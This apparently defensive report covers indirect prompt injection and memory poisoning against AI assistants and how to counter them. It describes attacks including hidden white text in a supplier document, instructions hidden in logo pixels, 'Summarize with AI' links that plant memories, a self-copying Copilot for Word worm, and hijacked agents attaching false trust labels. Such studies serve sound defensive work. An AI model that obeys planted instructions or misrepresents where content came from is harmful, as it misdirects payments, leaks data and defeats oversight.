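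Models were more resistant in other tests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that when Zscaler tested 26 models, a fake website that called itself authoritative fooled only two, and only when they had no genuine site to compare it with. This suggests that a second source can help a model recognise a false claim of authority.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a test in which the author invited strangers to email his assistant and try to get it to reveal a secret file. More than 6,000 emails arrived, including some from people posing as administrators, and the secret never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had standing instructions never to reveal credentials because of anything in an email. Because that rule depends on the channel a message arrives through, it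 applies whoever the sender claims to be. But the test covered only one assistant and one secret, and the assistant inferred partway through that it was probably part of a security exercise.

A model may also be able to judge a source but only do so when asked. *The Confidence Vulnerability*, a small self-published experiment, found that models handled malicious documents better when the user asked how trustworthy a document was instead of asking for a summary. Once the models decided that the documents were probably fabricated, appeals to institutional authority stopped working. The experiment had only two to four runs per model, so the result is a lead for further research, but it fits Schlichtkrull's finding that a background check on the source helped all 19 models he tested.

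### How vulnerable models were in 2026

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), published in October, is a study of 14 models. Its title describes a method that adapts the attacks and isolates one variable at a time, which is a sensible way to find out what makes an attack work. But Salbego's author page at eSecurity Planet lists him as founder and CEO of ClawSecure, which sells security for AI agents. This gives him a commercial interest in the problem appearing serious, so other researchers should repeat the study before anyone treats it as a measure of current models.

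*Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a larger competition, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To win, an attacker had to hijack the agent without leaving any sign the user would notice, and every model failed at least once. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, is also a security company, but it designed the contest with the UK and US government AI institutes and several AI developers.

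Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate browser test with 129 scenarios, the success rate was 3.7% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and zero with them. Anthropic published these figures about its own model, and they don't separate the effect of origin labels from that of the rest of the model's training.

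### What a label can guarantee

If the software stores the label separately from the text, nothing written in a document can change the label. The label is then a reliable record of how the text arrived, as long as the software assigns it correctly, but the model may not act on it every time.

Even a low failure rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. In the better of the two adaptive results above, 1.4% of attacks still succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so this is only a rough illustration.

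A model that follows every label would still repeat a swapped account number, because the number contains no instruction for the model to ignore. The label can also disappear when the assistant summarizes the text, because the ring design treats the summary as the model's own output.

An origin label is more dependable when both the model and ordinary software read it. If the label shows that the new account number came from an unverified edit, the payment system can hold the payment even when the model has accepted the number.

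## Blocking actions that unverified content has influenced

Software that runs between the model and its tools can use origin labels to decide whether to allow a requested action. By then the model has usually extracted, combined or summarised what it read, so the software needs a rule for how much to trust the resulting text, based on its sources.

### The trust rule

A value computed from several inputs takes the lowest trust among them:

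*trust of a result = lowest trust among its inputs*

A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted too, however harmless it looks. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across several requests, applies this rule to everything its quarantined model produces, so an attacker can't get untrusted text treated as trusted by having a model rewrite it.

The second half of the rule applies when the model calls a tool. The company sets a minimum trust level for each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of an email, and the call runs only if every sensitive argument meets its minimum. Wang and colleagues describe this as an extension of information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s.

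In an invented example, a company uses three levels. Level 3 is for the user's request and the developer's instructions, level 2 for company documents that have passed the checkpoint, and level 1 for everything from outside. Dana asks her assistant to email the quarterly report to lena@auditor.example. Three months later, she asks it to email the next report to the auditor, using the address on the auditor's website.

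| Argument | Minimum level | Dana gives the address | The address comes from the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Attached report | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Message text | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Outcome | | The software sends the email | The software holds it and asks Dana |

In the second case, the model works out the address from Dana's request (level 3) and the web page (level 1), so the address gets level 1. The software would hold the email whether the address belonged to the auditor or to an attacker, because it checks only where the address came from.

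The software has to label the decision to make a call as well as the call's arguments. Suppose Dana gives Lena's address early in a conversation and later asks for a summary of the auditor's website. The page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to email Lena the latest report. Every argument meets its minimum trust level, but Dana never asked for this email. SPA labels the decision by counting the trust of whatever led the agent to that step.

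### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the clearest early design. It keeps untrusted text away from the decision about what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. It doesn't see any emails, web pages or documents.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and calls the tools.
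3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools. The interpreter stores the extracted value with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

In one of their examples, the plan reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address, and sends Bob a message about a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step, because the plan is already complete. The attacker can still supply a false address for Bob, which is why the values need labels.

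Whether a label stops the message depends on the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agents mathematically, includes a CaMeL-style example where the policy requires a trusted subject and body but doesn't check the recipient. The address comes from an untrusted email and keeps its label, but the message still goes out. Under that policy, Dana's assistant could send the quarterly report to whatever address the website gave.

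The label also has to be right. In the false payment case, a CaMeL plan might read the merchant's terms, extract the account number and pay, under a policy that requires level 2 for account numbers. If the company trusts everything in the purchasing folder, the attacker's number gets level 2 and meets the requirement. If the company gives level 2 only to versions whose hash is on the approved list, version 15 gets level 1 and the policy would hold the payment.

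CaMeL checks its policies as the plan runs, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, for example by cutting a computer off from the network without approval, the extension shows the planner where, and the planner can add the missing step. The extension simplifies loops in the plan, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

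### Labels in the tool layer

Later systems also try to protect agents that decide what to do as they read. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with where systems attach labels. For example, an attacker hides an instruction in the pixels or metadata of a logo in an email signature. A text scanner finds nothing, but a tool that extracts text from images later turns the hidden data into words, which other agents treat as ordinary output from a colleague.

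Their defence, decode-time provenance binding, was published in October 2026 and works in the layer that carries all MCP tool calls. When a decoding tool returns text, the layer labels it as untrusted and signs the label with a key the agents never see. It also keeps a ledger that records which earlier results each result depends on and which untrusted text has entered each agent's context. When an agent asks for a critical action, such as exporting secrets or sending an email, the layer checks the ledger and blocks the action if either record contains untrusted text.

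The ledger matters because a hijacked agent can present a misleading label. In one test, the agent acted on the logo's instruction but attached a genuine "trusted" label from a harmless configuration file. Checking only the attached label allowed the export, but the layer blocked it because its own ledger recorded that the logo's text was in the agent's context.

The binding stopped all 24 hidden instructions in the main test, while a keyword scanner missed 15. But the binding doesn't examine an instruction's text, so trying 24 wordings and formats tests it much less than it tests a scanner. A simpler tracker with no signatures also stopped all 24. The signatures and the ledger showed a benefit only in the separate tests with dishonest agents.

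The published rule treats only the output of registered decoding tools, and anything derived from it, as untrusted. When Yocam and colleagues left a decoder unregistered, the attack succeeded. An ordinary document reader isn't a decoder, so the company would need another rule to catch the white sentence in Dana's terms document.

### Matching copied text

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) looks for copied wording instead. It is built into the agent's harness, the program that assembles the context and runs the tool calls. AGATE registers incoming text from files, web pages and tools, and stores fingerprints of it in 12-character pieces. When a call would send something across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the call's arguments with those fingerprints. It then checks whether the company allows text from the matching source to go to that destination. No language model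 takes part in the decision.

One of their examples shows why this method can catch attacks that a filter for hostile instructions misses. A maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record, which the domain's owner can read. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the value is a credential that works like a password for the server.

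AGATE separately checks who authorised the action. Permission can come from the company's settings or from a real approval in the harness, but never from text the agent has read. In one test, a file in the agent's memory contained a claim that the user had approved refunds indefinitely. When the settings allowed no tools in advance, AGATE denied the refund for lack of authorisation. When the settings broadly allowed the refund tool, the refund passed the authorisation check, and only the text matching could still block it.

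Text matching fails when the agent changes the wording. In a mailbox-cleaning test, AGATE denied one call, the agent rewrote the arguments, and a later call reached a simulated tool for permanent deletion. Matching also blocks legitimate copying. AGATE denied at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of the eight denials to legitimate reuse of text and two to files with similar names.

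In 12 scenarios with business tools, the call the attacker wanted appeared in all 12 on a platform where AGATE could only record calls, and in two on a platform where it could block them. These counts aren't attack success rates, because one of those two calls was a legitimate message to the right person. The two platforms also differed in other ways.

### Asking another model where a value came from

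A ledger can record exactly which texts went into a model, but not which of them influenced the output, because that happens inside the model. To be safe, a system has to assume that all of them did. Some systems use a second model to estimate which texts had an influence.

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, published in July, present ProvenanceGuard. It attaches no labels to the text. When an agent proposes an action that would change something, ProvenanceGuard has a language model work through three checks:

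1. Does this tool fit the step the agent is working on?
2. Can each value that ought to come from the context, such as an amount or a recipient, be traced to the request or to an earlier tool result?
3. Does the request allow only one reasonable action? The prompt for this check hides the agent's proposal, so that the model doesn't simply justify it.

If any check fails, ProvenanceGuard blocks the action, and the agent can ask the user what they meant.

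She and colleagues designed ProvenanceGuard for honest mistakes, such as an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him. They didn't test it against prompt injection. On recorded runs from Agent-SafetyBench, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of the mistaken runs, while a model that judged the action in one go missed 44.3%. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the rates were 18.7% and 32.4%.

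Those averages combine very different results from the models doing the checking. On WorkBench, ProvenanceGuard missed 0.3% of the mistakes with Gemini 3 Flash and 51.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With GPT-5 it missed 7.4%, more than the 2.3% GPT-5 missed when simply asked for a verdict.

ProvenanceGuard also doesn't rank its sources, so anything an earlier tool returned counts as evidence, including a stranger's web page. In Dana's case, it would trace the false account number to the terms document and probably let the payment through. Checking that a value has a source helps catch invented numbers but gives little protection against planted ones.

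*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, separates trusted from external material. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, and the invoice contains a line redirecting the payment to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but it has to take the recipient from the user.

Yan and colleagues train a small network on examples with known outcomes instead of programming this rule into PROVISO. The network learns to compare the proposed action with an alternative, which is either a refusal or another way to carry out the task. They trained the network separately for each test, so a company would need its own labelled examples.

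In the AgentDojo test, PROVISO chose between two complete attempts at the task, both made in a resettable copy of the environment. A company would have to build such a copy and pay for both attempts. The outside text also reached PROVISO as part of those attempts, without a separate label, so the low attack rate is weak evidence that information about the text's source reduced attacks. Yan and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed to defeat PROVISO.

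The table gives the main results. Each system faced different tasks and attacks, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode-time binding | 24 instructions hidden in a logo; 3 legitimate tasks | 0 of 24 | 2 of 3 tasks completed, or 3 of 3 after someone approved one value | Under 0.1 milliseconds for 10 linked results, 6.6 for 1,000 |
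| AGATE | 12 business scenarios; 11 harmless file scenarios | No usable rate | At least one denial in 6 of the 11; no completion rate | No live measurement |
| ProvenanceGuard | 210 recorded runs with a mistaken action, 360 without | No attacks in the test | Stopped 14.5% of the correct Agent-SafetyBench runs and 13.0% of the successful WorkBench runs | 2.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 7.5 with a small local model |
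| PROVISO | AgentDojo, with the model Gemma 4 31B | 0.28% | 85.4% of tasks completed under attack, 87.6% without | Two trial attempts per task; no timing in the main results |

### Exact tracking or a good guess

Exact tracking errs only by blocking too much, as long as every message passes through the layer that keeps the ledger. If one agent paraphrases a hostile instruction to another over a channel outside that layer, the record is incomplete and the protection fails. A model that infers influence can allow more useful work, but it can block too much or too little, and an attacker may be able to influence its judgement.

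*Sightline* (2026) tries to combine the two. It uses the term "label creep" for the labels a call picks up from inputs that didn't affect it. Sightline estimates which inputs did affect the call and keeps only their labels. An ordinary policy then blocks any call that has side effects and still carries an untrusted label. None of the 34 attack calls in its AgentDojo test got through, but with so few calls, the true rate at which attacks get through could be up to about 10%.

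In a separate measurement, with the model Gemma as the agent, Sightline scored the planted text's influence higher for an attack call than for a harmless call about 84% of the time. Because harmless calls sometimes scored higher than attacks, any threshold the company sets will block some harmless calls or let some attacks through.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) relies less on tracing influence and makes its decision just before each tool runs. The paper uses a mail skill to explain why approving a tool in advance isn't enough. The skill's code always sends whatever text the model writes. One version of the skill instructs the model to fill in a fixed template, while another instructs it to copy a password into the email. Both versions have the same code, so inspecting it can't tell them apart. Just before the email goes out, the software can see the text being sent and what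 the user asked for.

At that point, PACE checks whether untrusted text could have influenced the call and whether the user's request authorises what the call would do. Li and colleagues ran 1,167 paired cases with parts of the system switched off and found that most of the protection came from the second check. This is encouraging for companies that can't trace every influence, because comparing a payment with a request is easier than reconstructing how a model arrived at the payment.

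In eight sets of tests, PACE reduced the agent's ordinary performance by at most three percentage points, and none of 30 attempts by an adaptive attacker succeeded. However, Li and colleagues' mathematical guarantee applies to a stricter version than the one they tested. The tested version can allow a call that the influence check has blocked if the request authorises the call.

### When one sentence lowers everything after it

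The main objection to the trust rule is that it can stop an assistant from doing its job. If the software treats the context as a single block, one untrusted sentence lowers the trust level of everything the model writes afterwards.

Suppose 5% of the items an assistant reads are untrusted, and each task involves 20 items chosen independently. About 64% of tasks will include at least one untrusted item (1 − 0.95²⁰), rising to 92% with 50 items per task. The software would hold the sensitive actions in all those tasks, including the many unrelated to the untrusted item.

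One response is to keep untrusted text in a separate context, as CaMeL does. The planner is never exposed to that text, so the plan keeps the user's level of trust. However, this makes the assistant less flexible. If Dana asks her assistant to do whatever the warehouse's latest email requests, the planner can't write the steps because it has no access to the email.

*ATrust* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the agent completed 37% of tasks under attack, compared with 61% without any defence. Completion fell from 65% to 56% in banking and from 51% to 5% in travel. The paper presents a competing defence, and the model it used is old and small. A stronger model would probably write better plans. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded in banking, Slack or office tasks. In travel, 0.7% succeeded, the same as with no defence.

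Another reply is to let only typed values out of the untrusted context. The quarantined model can return a date, a number or an email address, but no free text. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a date. But the value can still be false, and an account number is the kind of value Dana's attacker wanted to change, so the system shouldn't trust a value more because of its type. A fixed list of choices gives better protection, because the attacker can then only pick a supplier the company already pays. The assistant loses whatever doesn't fit the type, such as the merchant's note that the new account applies only from April.

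The third reply is to ask the user. In Yocam and colleagues' test, the layer at first blocked a legitimate payment because the invoice number came from a scanned image. After someone with authority approved that number, the layer allowed the payment but still blocked an attack from the same image. AGATE ties each approval to the exact arguments, so an agent can't get approval for one recipient and then switch to another. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses.

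Confirmation requires the user's attention. Neither evaluation measured how carefully real people check these requests, and their checks can fail for the same reasons as a second employee's review. Dana would probably agree quickly to a request to "approve 14 payments". A better request would show her the old and new account numbers, with a note that the new one comes from an unapproved edit.

A company can reduce the number of requests by asking only when a high-stakes action relies on low-trust content. An unverified web page can safely supply the wording of an internal note, but it shouldn't supply the recipient of a payment. *APPA* (2026) supports this by letting a company set a separate minimum for each tool. The company can also label its tools gradually without loosening the checks, because a call that passes with some labels missing would also pass with all of them in place.

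### Harm without a blocked action

These systems control what an assistant does, but what it writes can also harm people. Suppose the assistant reads the altered terms and reports, "The timber merchant has changed banks. The new account number is below." The assistant makes no payment, so the software has nothing to block. Dana reads the message, opens her bank's website and pays the attacker herself.

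She could also undo the protection without noticing. If she copies the number into a new request and asks the assistant to pay it, the number now comes from the user and gets the highest level of trust.

Yocam and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't protect the text of a summary, and they didn't measure how often a planted instruction distorts one. SPA goes a little further by checking each item it displays to the user against a policy. An assistant could also print a warning beside any figure from an unverified source. That would help Dana, but a summary drawn from a dozen web pages might need a warning on every line.

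An answer can also leak data, as Copilot's did in EchoLeak. Software that checks only tool calls would miss this kind of leak, so the check has to cover the answer too.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, lists other gaps in CaMeL. An attacker may be able to combine actions that the policy allows individually, or use a side channel, where the pattern of an agent's actions reveals something that no single message contains. For example, a plan might open one harmless web page if a contract has been signed and a different one if it hasn't. The owner of those pages would learn from the visit alone whether the contract had been signed.

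Labels also can't identify false content from a genuine source, such as the dishonest clerk at the timber merchant. They work only if the software keeps them, because a note that the assistant saves without its label can later be treated as trusted text.

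## Finding and removing the copies an attack leaves behind

By the time Dana's company deletes the white sentence from the terms document, the false account number may already be in other places, because assistants copy text as part of their ordinary work. Text made from an artifact is called a derived copy, and it can outlast the original by months.

| Derived copy | Who or what appears to be the source | What the copy usually no longer shows |
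|---|---|---|
| Index passage | The document, or nothing if the index has merged the passage with other text | Who edited the document, and in which version |
| Cached summary | The assistant | The original wording, and which file each statement came from |
| Assistant memory | The user, as a preference or a known fact | The page or file that led the assistant to save it |
| Forwarded message | The colleague who forwarded it | The first sender's headers and authentication results |
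| Document the assistant wrote | The employee who asked for it | The files the assistant drew on |

Most of these copies look more trustworthy than the original. A stranger's email may fail DMARC, but when a colleague forwards it, the new message passes the check for the company's own domain. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco security researcher Idan Habler calls mixing untrusted data with trusted data "trust laundering" and says the result is very hard to trace because it blends in with the assistant's normal reasoning. His example is MemoryTrap, a since-fixed method of compromising the memory of the coding assistant Claude Code. One poisoned memory could spread to other sessions, users and the helper agents that Claude Code starts.

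### Memories planted through links

In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of companies that try to change what people's AI assistants remember. Its researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts aimed at assistants' memories, from 31 companies in 14 industries.

The prompts were mostly behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, the assistant saves the company's advertising as the user's own preference, and weeks later the user has no reason to connect a recommendation with that click.

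All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, including a security vendor. Free tools that generate the links made this easy. A criminal could use the same method to plant a false bank account.

The study counted attempts and doesn't report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The count comes from email traffic, so it leaves out links that appeared only on websites.

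To find these links, Microsoft suggests searching emails and Teams messages for URLs that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". Companies that use Safe Links, a Defender feature that checks links when people click them, can also see who clicked. The searches go back 30 days at most and miss prompts with other wording. A click doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything, so the investigator should also check the user's saved memories, which Copilot lists in its settings.

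### Memories planted by documents

A document can also plant a memory. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a biography of Einstein with instructions hidden in the middle. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one and asked whether it had been helpful. Either a yes or a no triggered the instructions, and Copilot saved the attacker's text as a memory. An investigator who looked only at the prompt just before the memory was saved would therefore see a harmless "yes" or "no".

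The memory affected all the user's later conversations until someone deleted it by hand. Rehberger could also delete existing memories this way, which an attacker might do to hide evidence of the attack. Microsoft told him in December 2025 that it had fixed both problems.

Rehberger quotes Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, which said that memory actions left no entries in Purview's audit log. By 22 June, Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) said that Copilot recorded memory updates in the audit logs, where analysts can search the MemoryUpdated field. For an incident before this logging began, a missing log entry is not evidence that the memory stayed the same.

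### Documents that carry the attack forward

A hostile document can also get an assistant to write more hostile documents. Data scientist Håkon Måløy's post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 28 July 2026) demonstrates this in Copilot for Word.

An employee uses a document with hidden instructions as source material for a new report. Copilot alters the report as the attacker wants (in Måløy's test, it halved the figures in a financial report) and copies the hidden instructions into it. When a colleague later uses that report as source material, Copilot alters the colleague's document and copies the instructions again, even if the attacker's document no longer exists.

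According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, employees don't have to attach the hostile file, because Copilot can find it while searching their OneDrive for relevant material.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March. Microsoft's first fix, in early April, blocked his original wording, but by 9 April he had a new version that worked. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and a day later he reproduced the attack on GPT-5.6. The attack still worked when he published, 144 days after his report, and he left out the exact wording. A demonstration like this can't show how fast the text would spread through a real company, which depends on how many new carriers each document produces on average. If that number is below one, the spread eventually stops.

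The main difficulty for an investigator is that an honest employee created each infected report on a familiar device and in a genuine session, so it passes the sign-in checks. The evidence is in the record of what the assistant read before writing the report.

### Tracing the copies in the invented case

Suppose three assistants passed on the false account number before the merchant phoned:

- Terms document → Dana's assistant (12 March) → a memory in Dana's account
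- Terms document → Omar's assistant (13 March) → a supplier guide
- Supplier guide → Ruth's assistant (16 March) → a budget memo

Dana's memory holds the new account number as a fact about the merchant. The supplier guide contains the number and a copy of the white sentence. The budget memo says only that the merchant has a new account ending in 4471 and that the company should pay it before the end of the month.

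The investigator first searches for the hash of version 16 of the terms document, the version Dana's assistant read. This finds the document itself and would find any exact copy, such as an email attachment. It misses the three derived copies because the assistants wrote new text. It also misses version 15 because a colleague corrected the delivery address between the two versions.

She then searches for the words of the white sentence and finds the supplier guide. A search for the account number that ignores spaces also finds Dana's memory, if it covers memories. Neither search finds the memo. A search for text with a similar meaning might, but it would also return many genuine documents about paying the merchant.

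Finally, she follows the reads and writes forward from 23:40 on 10 March, when the attacker saved the sentence. She looks for Copilot records that list the terms document and finds Dana's and Omar's. Omar's also lists the supplier guide as a file Copilot created. She searches for records that list the guide and finds Ruth's, which leads to the memo. She keeps going until a search returns nothing new.

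| Method | Supplier guide | Budget memo | Dana's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Search for the white sentence | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Search for the account number | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it if the search covers memories |
| Following reads and writes | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it if the log records memory updates |

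Following the reads and writes works best here, but it depends on complete logs. If Omar had pasted the terms into the guide himself, no Copilot record would connect the two documents, and only a text search would find the guide. An assistant can also read the terms document and pass on nothing harmful, so somebody has to open each item on the list.

### Removing the copies

1. **End the attacker's access.** The company should already have ended the stolen session. It should also reset the manager's password and remove any applications or sharing links the attacker created, or the attacker can put the text back. Ending a session doesn't clean an assistant's memory. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* describes a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, since patched, where stored instructions could survive after the user's sessions had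 ended. PointGuard AI sells security products, but the point is easy to check by opening the saved memories.

2. **List every file the attacker changed.** The session identifier connects the edit to the attacker's other activity. Each changed file is a new starting point for the search above. Purview has a tool for this, Data Security Investigations, which Microsoft (2026) lists as launched in May. The investigator searches the audit log by time, user, activity or keyword, and the tool collects the files involved.

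3. **Quarantine the copies.** Export each item with its identifier and history, then move it to a place that no assistant can search. For a memory, the investigator should save the text and date before deleting the entry. Purview's eDiscovery tool can find and remove copies inside the company. It can't remove a message that someone has forwarded outside, so the company has to warn the recipient.

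4. **Restore clean versions.** Version 14 of the terms has no white sentence, but it also lacks the corrected delivery address, which someone has to add again. The supplier guide and budget memo never had a clean version, so Omar and Ruth need to rewrite the affected parts from the restored terms.

5. **Rebuild the index from the clean files.** Removing one passage may not be enough, because some indexes merge text from several documents, as LightRAG does. Microsoft runs the index for Copilot, so there the company should at least check that searches no longer return the old text.

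6. **Clear the affected memories.**

7. **Rerun the original request** on an isolated copy of the system.

### Why memories are hard to clean

Some memory systems mark an outdated entry as revoked instead of deleting it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether that mark has any effect. They gave five memory systems an old company policy and its replacement, then had an agent make a decision that depended on the policy.

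Two of the systems returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above the current one, although one did so only after the researchers changed a default setting. With these two systems, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. An instruction to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was outdated. When software filtered out revoked entries at retrieval, no agent took the unsafe action. After an attack, an investigator should therefore save a copy of the hostile memory and then delete it, or confirm that retrieval excludes it.

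Shen and colleagues also built a guard that compares contradictory memories and withholds the older one. That makes sense for policies that a company has updated. But after an attack, the false account number is usually the newer entry, so the guard would withhold the true one.

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven ways to clean a poisoned memory store. He planted 30 hostile entries and gave each procedure a score:

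*score = harmonic mean(share of hostile entries removed, share of useful entries kept) × resistance to the attack coming back*

For example, a procedure that removed 80% of the hostile entries and kept 90% of the useful ones, with no deleted entries coming back, would score about 0.85. Deleting the whole store would score zero because it keeps nothing useful.

Deleting entries by their recorded source scored highest, at 0.64. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036, since a false fact can look ordinary. No automatic method could remove a hostile statement from inside a legitimate memory without destroying the useful part, so a person has to edit those entries. Munirathinam designed both the memory format and the benchmark, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

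*MemSecBench* (2026), which tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model, also found that the main obstacle to selective repair was keeping the harmless memories intact. Results are better when the investigator knows exactly what to delete. In *MemPoison* (2026), where the researchers had planted the entry themselves, deleting it and repeating the search restored clean behaviour in over 90% of the poisoned cases at three levels of difficulty. *MemAudit* (2026) addresses the more realistic case where nobody knows which memory caused the harmful behaviour. It ranks memories by how much they influenced that behaviour and by how unusual they look among the others. Removing the top-ranked ones substantially reduced attacks in question answering and longer interactive tasks.

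Deleting the planted entry may still leave its effects. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes an agent's memory as something that each session updates:

*memory after session t = update(memory after session t − 1, events of session t)*

A false entry from one session can therefore influence what the assistant saves in the next. If Dana's assistant used the false number in a later conversation and saved a note about it, that note would remain after she deleted the first memory, so the investigator has to review everything the assistant has saved since 12 March. If that is too much, it may be quicker to restore the memory from before that date and add the useful entries back.

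### What a clean rerun does not prove

Suppose the false payment appears in 17 of 20 reruns with the old document and old memory, and in none of 20 after the clean-up. This is good evidence that the clean-up fixed this request, although after only 20 reruns, the true rate could still be as high as about 17%.

Hostile text can also remain in memory when a test shows no harm. In *MemSecBench*, hostile content got into memory in 84.2% of cases on average, the agent recalled it in 76.1%, and the attack caused the intended harm in 50.3%. So in about a third of all cases, the agent had a poisoned memory but the test showed no harm.

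The text may also affect answers to a different question from the one tested. A memory about supplier contracts might not affect a payment request, and a test from Dana's account can't reveal what is in Ruth's. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia warns in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that one test in one sitting reveals very little about how an assistant will behave after weeks of accumulated memory.

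The company can reasonably close the case when:

- someone has examined every file the attacker's session changed;
- following the reads and writes turns up nothing new, and the case notes list any gaps in the logs;
- searches for the white sentence and the false account number return only the evidence copies and the superseded versions;
- the attacker's sessions, applications and sharing links no longer work;
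- the original request and several related ones give correct answers from each affected account;
- someone has checked every payment to the merchant since 10 March against the old account number.

The search for the account number should continue for a few months afterwards, because a laptop that has been offline can upload an old copy weeks later, and somebody may reopen an old attachment.

### What to record for the next investigation

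In the invented case, the investigator had to reconstruct the path from the terms document to the budget memo from three people's logs. The work would take minutes if each memory and document kept its own record of:

- the identifier and version of every item the assistant read before writing it;
- the user, session and request that led to it;
- what the assistant added or changed, and when;
- whether a person confirmed it;
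- which assistants have read it since;
- when it expires or is due for review.

Several proposals cover parts of this list. Microsoft wants security teams to have a record of attempts to access a memory and of what changed in it, when, why and from where. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint would store each memory with its source, the type of source, a risk score and whether the user confirmed it. Forcepoint would also hold any new memory that contradicts an existing one until the user confirms it, and treat bank details as high-risk whatever their source. Måløy suggests that documents written by an assistant should record their sources and the model's changes. Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* reports that this would make it possible to trace an infection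 later, but would not prevent one.

The record needs to identify the exact version of the source. If Dana's memory listed only "purchasing folder", a procedure that deletes everything from untrusted sources would leave the memory in place, because the company trusts that folder. If the memory listed version 16 of the terms document, the investigator could delete everything that came from versions 15 and 16 and keep the rest. Ordinary software should write this record, because a hijacked assistant could enter a false source.
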